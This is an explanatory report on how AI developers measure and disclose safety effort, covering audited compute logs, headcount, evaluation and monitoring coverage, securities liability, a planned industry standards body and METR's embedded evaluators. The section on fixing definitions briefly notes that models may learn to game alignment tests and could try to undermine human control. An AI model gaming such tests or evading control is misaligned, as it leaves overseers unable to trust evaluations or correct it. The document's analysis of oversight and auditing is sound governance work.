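The clearest safety-related number is the share of the board that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust controls, and even that depends on what one counts. On the filing's cover, Anthropic credits the trust with a majority of the board, but *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a more complicated arrangement. The trust elects three of the seven directors by itself. It also nominates another, who can't be appointed or removed without the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. The trust therefore chooses four of the seven directors (57 percent) if the nomination counts, but three (43 percent) if only the directors it elects by itself count.

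Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as trying to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal company, and thought it played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti objected that it describes harms in terms of what they could cost Anthropic, not how they would affect the people who suffer them. He acknowledged that this is mostly what a prospectus is for, and proposed a separate public statement of risk for people other than investors.

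### Liability for a filing and for a blog post

A false number in a registration statement exposes a company to much more liability than the same number on its blog. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares issued under the statement can sue if it contained an important falsehood when it took effect. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors, underwriters and the executives who signed are also liable unless they can show they took reasonable care.

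An investor who sues over a blog post usually has to rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud, and prove that the company acted deliberately or recklessly and that the false statement caused a loss. Suppose a developer reports a safety share of 6 percent, but the true figure is 3 percent because an engineer mislabelled some jobs. If the figure mattered to investors and the stock had fallen below the offering price, they might have a good claim over the figure in a registration statement but almost none over the same figure in a blog post.

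A blog post still carries some legal risk for developers. California's SB 53 prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and $1 million is small for a company that takes in $17 billion in a quarter.

Omitting a figure carries less legal risk than reporting a wrong one. Section 11 covers omissions only where a rule requires the fact or where leaving it out makes something else misleading, and no SEC rule requires a safety share. Companies also have a reason to prefer words to numbers, because a percentage can be proved wrong, while US courts often treat phrases like "safety-first" as too vague for an investor to rely on. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's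 president, stressed the company's "safety-first" culture on the day of its listing in November.

Long lists of risks also protect a company, because investors can't easily complain about a danger it warned them of. Anthropic seems aware that candour carries legal risk too, since it told investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". But a warning doesn't protect a company completely. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for describing security failures as a possibility when it already knew of one. So warning investors about what its models "may" do helps Anthropic only if it also gave them a fair account of what the models had already done.

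Stricter liability doesn't mean anyone has checked the contents. The amendment's cover states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and Rijo noted the accounts for the latest quarter were unaudited. The SEC reviews filings and asks questions, but it does not inspect a company's chip logs or monitoring systems.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has served its stated purpose. Delaware, where it is incorporated, does not require an outside standard or an auditor for these reports. Experts told Ortutay that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society, and Chakravorti said that its disclosures so far describe effort more than results. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, was more hopeful and expected a listed company to disclose much more,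 partly because investors would keep asking.

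## Which rules would make the figures harder to game

No single rule would fix every safety figure, because a different definitional choice had the largest effect on each one. Several of the ranges below come from invented companies.

| Figure | Choice that moved it most | Rule that would help | Gaming that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20 percent pledge | One-off stock or continuing share: a 40-fold gap (invented) | Promise a stated amount, in a stated unit, for each year | Supplying the least useful chips |
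| Safety's share of research compute | Whether mixed-purpose work counts: 4 or 20 percent (invented) | Give that work its own line | Labelling capabilities research as safety |
| Safety headcount | Which jobs, out of which total: 1.5 to 25 percent (invented) | Count time spent on defined tasks | Rewriting job descriptions |
| Evaluation coverage | What counts as a model and as a test: 20 to 100 percent (invented) | List every version with the tests it received | Running quick, easy tests |
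| Attack success rate | Setting, attempts and safeguards: 0 to 79 percent for one model | Use a shared test with fixed conditions | Training on similar attacks |
| Monitoring coverage | Which activity to include: 71 or 100 percent (invented) | Divide by all agent activity | Running monitors that miss a lot |
| Reportable incidents | Which law applies, and how to read it: 0 to 10 | Report unexpected events even if nobody was hurt | Looking less hard |
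| Amazon's AI-related abuse reports | Whether unconfirmed matches count: 1.1 million or 4,376 | Count confirmed cases and give the amount searched | Searching material unlikely to contain abuse |

Some of these figures are much easier to check than others. Chips leave logs whether or not anyone plans to publish them, so a company that wants to overstate its safety compute has to mislabel or falsify records that an auditor can read. An auditor can confirm from payroll that a department employs 60 people, but has to rely on job descriptions and interviews to find out whether they work on safety. Incidents go unrecorded until somebody looks for them, so a company can keep its count low by not looking. Outsiders can repeat an attack test if they have access to the model, so that figure is easier to check than a headcount.

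### A compute log that an auditor can check

Verified compute allocation disclosures are regular, audited reports on how a developer uses its chips. Lifland made the case for them on 10 November 2026, and Dean and Larsen, also writing for the AI Futures Project, proposed a method a week later. It has seven steps:

1. Log every workload, with its owner or account, type of chip, hours and time. Entries for research jobs also include the code and data.
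2. Convert the hours on different chips to one unit, such as hours on an H100.
3. Classify each workload as capabilities or non-capabilities, using both AI and people.
4. Estimate idle capacity, including spare machines, downtime and new racks that nobody has started to use.
5. Publish the allocation, perhaps every two weeks, with the method, the conversion ratios, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimated error rate.
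6. Describe a random sample of the non-capabilities projects, perhaps 30, drawn in proportion to the compute they used.
7. Have an independent auditor verify the disclosure.

AI agents now start many jobs themselves, so the log links each research job to the agent that started it and to any further jobs it starts. Without those links, an auditor might see thousands of small jobs and have to guess what they were for. The estimate of idle capacity matters because a company could otherwise describe unexplained hours as downtime. In Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure, idle chips account for 7 percent of compute, more than the 4 percent that goes to non-capabilities research.

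In the classification step, work with any positive effect on capabilities counts as capabilities research, even if it also makes models safer. Dean and Larsen think the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from compute it has classified as non-capabilities. But measuring the whole safety effort would require listing mixed-purpose work separately.

The random sample is a check on misclassification. Suppose a fraction f of the compute in the non-capabilities category really went to capabilities research. If the 30 draws are independent, the chance that at least one of them picks a mislabelled project is:

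1 − (1 − f)^30

A random sample of 30 draws has a 96 percent chance of including some mislabelled compute if 10 percent of the total is mislabelled, and a 45 percent chance if 2 percent is. A company that published a fresh sample every two weeks would make 780 draws a year, which would almost certainly include some mislabelled compute even if it made up only 1 percent of the total. Splitting a mislabelled project into small pieces wouldn't help hide it, because the pieces would use the same total compute. But the company writes the project descriptions, so the auditor would have to compare them with the code.

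Dean and Larsen don't think this basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even under that pressure.

An audit with an error of 6 percent could show that a company had cut its capabilities research by half, yet be unable to confirm that safety research took 4 percent of compute. In the sample disclosure, capabilities research takes 64 percent of compute, so an error of 6 percentage points would leave no doubt that it is the largest use. But 6 points is more than the share for all non-capabilities research. If the error is instead 6 percent of the capabilities figure, it comes to 3.8 points, which is still nearly as much as that share.

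Dean and Larsen worry mainly about misclassified work and compute held outside the company. Lifland divides the auditor's job into two matching checks: whether the compute the auditor can see went where the company claims, and whether the company is using other compute out of sight. The logs help with the first check but not the second, since hidden chips would not appear in them. An auditor could look for hidden chips by comparing the logs with purchase orders, cloud bills and electricity use.

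Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state in each report that they are not misclassifying capabilities work or moving it to outside compute. Investors and regulators would then have a specific statement to hold a company to. Executives could still lie, and staff could conspire without their knowledge, but Dean and Larsen expect that chief executives and boards would order internal checks to avoid publishing something false. They wrote the proposal quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

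### A minimum standard

A minimum standard for all the figures would have six parts:

- a fixed, written definition
- the numerator and denominator as amounts, not only as a percentage
- a separate line for mixed-purpose work
- a full reporting period
- restatement of earlier figures after a change
- assurance, meaning a check by an independent party

Other fields already use most of these rules. For example, Regulation G requires companies to reconcile their own profit measures with the standard ones, and the Digital Services Act's templates give every platform the same tables and reporting periods.

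| Figure | Numerator and denominator | Separate lines | Period | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Safety research and all research, in one unit | Mixed-purpose research, safeguard classifiers, idle chips | A full quarter | Recalculate from the logs |
| Headcount | Full-time equivalents on defined safety tasks, and all staff | Contractors, people with mixed duties | Average over a year | Compare with payroll and interview a sample of staff |
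| Evaluation coverage | Versions tested, and versions released or used by staff | Results carried over from earlier models, inconclusive tests | A full year | Compare with release and usage records |
| Attack success rate | Successful attacks and attempts, in each setting | Borderline answers | Date and model version of each test | Repeat the test |
| Monitoring coverage | Actions checked, and all agent actions | Activity that is only sampled | A full quarter | Stage harmful actions and count the misses |
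| Incidents | Confirmed events, and activity searched | Near misses, suspected events | A full year, with dates of occurrence and discovery | Search a sample of transcripts again |

Reporting amounts as well as shares shows whether a falling share means less safety work or only more of other work. If a developer raises its safety compute from 40 to 50 units while its total research compute doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, safety's share falls from 4 to 2.5 percent, even though safety compute grew by a quarter.

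Reporting mixed-purpose work on a separate line would let readers apply their own definition of safety. Anthropic left such work out of its estimate that safety takes 6 percent of research compute. If Anthropic published how much compute the mixed-purpose work used, a reader who thought half of it should count as safety could add that half to the estimate.

Requiring figures to cover the full reporting period would prevent a company from choosing a flattering week. Suppose safety research uses 3 units of compute in every week of a 13-week quarter. All research, including safety, uses 100 units a week for 11 weeks and 30 units in each of two quiet weeks between large training runs. Safety's share is 3 percent in a busy week, 10 percent in a quiet week, and 3.4 percent over the whole quarter.

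A written definition is of little use if two people applying it get different answers. A developer could have two reviewers independently classify the same sample of projects and publish how often they agree, as OpenAI did with the clinicians who graded ChatGPT's answers. If the reviewers disagreed on a fifth of the projects, a small change in the safety share from one quarter to the next would mean little.

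Some figures are easier to restate than others. A company that keeps its compute logs can reclassify old workloads under a new definition. To restate an attack test result, it has to run the older model on the new test, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8. Staff may not remember how they divided their time two years ago, so a company that changes its headcount definition should publish the count under both definitions for at least one year.

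### Who might set the rules

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to write some of the rules themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they planned to create a standards body without government oversight, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and wanted it running by early 2027 at the latest. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers.

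The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report.

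The body has four planned functions. It would support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. A rule about voluntary commitments might have settled what OpenAI's 20 percent commitment meant before anyone argued about it. None of the four directly covers shares of compute or staff, though accredited auditors could check those.

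The working group had not decided whether the body proposed in the plan should test models itself. Some members thought the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some of this testing, might lack the resources to keep up. Stan notes that nobody has yet set out the body's enforcement powers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Six METR staff now have access to almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). They also have company hardware and office space. Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis, though it could have vetoed publication of METR's October review of its monitoring.

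Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in frontier models and should not hold equity in the company they assess. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic and other companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, so other developers may make similar arrangements.

METR's November assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research gives an idea of the work involved in an outside check. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, AI use, training compute and headcount. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for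 analysing the data. An evaluator with this access could probably check a published safety share too, since it would already have much of the underlying data.

The terms let Anthropic redact anything that was not public. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on what was redacted. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

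Under such terms, readers miss much more in some reports than in others. METR stated in its spring report on four developers that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked. But the November assessment was published without most of its key evidence.

Outside access can still correct a misleading impression. In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it called a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less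 than two".

That wording mattered because Anthropic's policy includes a doubling in the rate of progress in its threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### Governments and levels of assurance

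Embedded evaluators need a company's consent, but governments can compel disclosure. California's law relies on public bodies to check what companies claim, though Ziosi and colleagues think the state needs more capacity for evaluation. The European Commission's AI Office can already demand documents and fine developers.

Anthropic's chief executive has also called for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that it cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of AI's self-improvement, and slower development at the frontier. Limits on speed would make reliable figures more important, because a company could then gain months of extra research by understating a number.

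A legal requirement would also have to specify how thorough each check should be. Financial auditors giving limited assurance report that they found no sign of an important error, while those giving reasonable assurance do more testing and state that a figure is fairly presented. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for AI developers. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited time, and the highest is continuous verification that should withstand deliberate deception.

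Limited assurance is probably enough for a safety headcount that affects only a company's reputation. A legal cap on capabilities research would need close to the highest level of assurance, since a company could gain a lead over its rivals by cheating.

### Fixing definitions too early

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, worries that people are talking about verification and auditing before the science can support them. She points out that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to game them.

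Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for governments, which risk locking in ineffective policies if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. A bad definition could do particular harm in AI safety, because if it covered only the kinds of research that existed in 2026, a company that tried a new kind of safety research would see its official safety share fall.

This objection is strong against auditing a conclusion such as "the risk is low", but much weaker against auditing records. An auditor can confirm how many chip-hours a project used without deciding whether the project made anyone safer. If a company keeps its logs and reports mixed-purpose work separately, researchers can recalculate the share when they have a better definition. Waiting for that definition would be worse, because nobody can reconstruct logs that a company never kept. Cotra's own remedy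 is for companies to publish more evidence, which fits a requirement to publish amounts and methods.

### Trade secrets

Anthropic names compute and training information as examples of what it can't share publicly for commercial reasons. A rival that knew how much compute a developer used for research might be able to estimate the size of the developer's next model. Publishing the numerator and denominator as amounts would therefore reveal more than the percentages Dean and Larsen use in their sample disclosure.

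A company could give the auditor the actual amounts of compute and publish only an index, with its research compute in the first quarter set at 100. If it later reported 5 units for safety out of 200 in total, readers would know the safety share and how fast both amounts had grown, but not how many chips the company had. Rivals would still learn the growth rate, so the company might want to publish a few months late. Lifland considers verification essential and public disclosure desirable but less necessary. Verification without public disclosure could be enough for a regulator, but everyone else would have to trust the regulator.

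Redactions like Anthropic's in November can have a safety benefit as well as a commercial one, since publishing methods that speed up one company's research would speed up its rivals' research too. But this reason doesn't apply to most of the figures in the minimum standard, such as how many evaluators a company employs or what share of its agents' actions it monitors, because knowing them wouldn't help anyone build a better model.

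When evidence really is dangerous to publish, METR's right to disclose whether its findings depend on redacted material is a reasonable minimum. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if the report would not have been released otherwise. He also suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. Legislators could then check whether the redactions hid anything that should have been public.

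### Poor research to meet a quota

Some people want rules that set a minimum safety share, as well as rules for reporting it. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a November post on LessWrong, ptd (2026) proposed that developers commit 25 percent of their compute to safety once their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The share would rise as models improved. At the time of the attack that ptd used for comparison, the strongest public model scored 169.

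The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where ptd estimates that safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. The score of 205 comes from a rough comparison of damages. ptd estimates that the worst AI-related attack so far cost $3 billion to $6 billion and that the Chernobyl disaster cost $700 billion. If danger doubles with every 5 points, as ptd assumes, a model that scores 205 is about 150 times as dangerous as one that scores 169. Damage would then be roughly $440 billion to $880 billion, about the scale of Chernobyl. ptd calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified and the 25 percent "obviously, not enough". ptd values the commitment mainly as a precedent.

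The nuclear comparison doesn't support a quota very well. Nuclear regulators tell operators what a plant must withstand, and the share of cost that goes to safety follows from that. A plant that met the same requirements more cheaply would be just as safe, but an AI developer that found a cheaper way to do its safety research would fall below its quota.

A developer could also meet the quota without doing any additional safety work. The company in Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure uses 4 percent of its compute for non-capabilities research, 4 percent for safeguard classifiers and 64 percent for capabilities research. If the quota covered all three kinds of safety-related work, the company could reach 25 percent by relabelling 17 of the 64 points as mixed-purpose safety research. China's tax break for research led to similar relabelling. Even if an auditor prevented this, the company could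 still meet the quota with accurate logs and nearly worthless research, by running the same safety experiments several times or testing harmless models at great length.

One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would be somewhat harder to game. It would reserve at least 70 percent of compute for serving customers and at least 25 percent for what the paper calls "transparent-safety" research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. If outside researchers could see the safety work, they could point out useless experiments. They would also need some say in what counted toward the 25 percent, since a company could publish a great deal of dull research.

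An economic model gives some support to committing early. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) found that choosing a constant safety share before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. In the baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety research early cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent under a less pessimistic assumption. But Gan assumes that safety compute produces knowledge that reduces risk, and a quota can't guarantee that. The exception for work that advances capabilities is another reason to keep mixed-purpose work on a separate line.

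A quota would be safer after several months of audited reporting without one. Auditors would know roughly what share each company reached when it had no quota to meet, and could spot a sudden jump in one category. People who expect dangerous models very soon may not want to wait, but disclosures every two weeks would provide 13 figures in half a year, and companies could start before any law required them to.

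### Rules written by the companies they measure

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused its leading US competitors of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails, but asked who would write them and "whose interests the rules are protecting", The Straits Times reported. According to 李, some people in the industry similarly worry that the standards could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who might have little say in them.

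The three companies also stand to gain from figures that look good. They could agree on a definition of safety research broad enough to raise the share each one reports, and all three would still pass an honest audit. The body's first evaluations would probably not cover Meta or many open-model developers, so some of the companies with the weakest published records might face no common standard.

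The small pool of experts makes independence harder. 李 lists Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, as a possible scientific adviser, though the working group had not yet approached everyone on the list. If she took the position and stayed at METR, the head of an evaluator would be advising the body that accredits evaluators.

Hassabis wrote that funding would have to be substantial and come mostly from industry, to attract skilled staff and pay for the compute that large-scale tests need. The companies also know their own systems best, and a definition written without them might be impossible to apply to real chip logs. So it makes sense for them to help draft the rules and pay for the checks, as long as they don't choose their own auditors or have the final say on definitions.

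FINRA's members pay for it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve most of its rules, and US law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no government agency approving its rules, and it couldn't make rivals join unless a law gave it that power.
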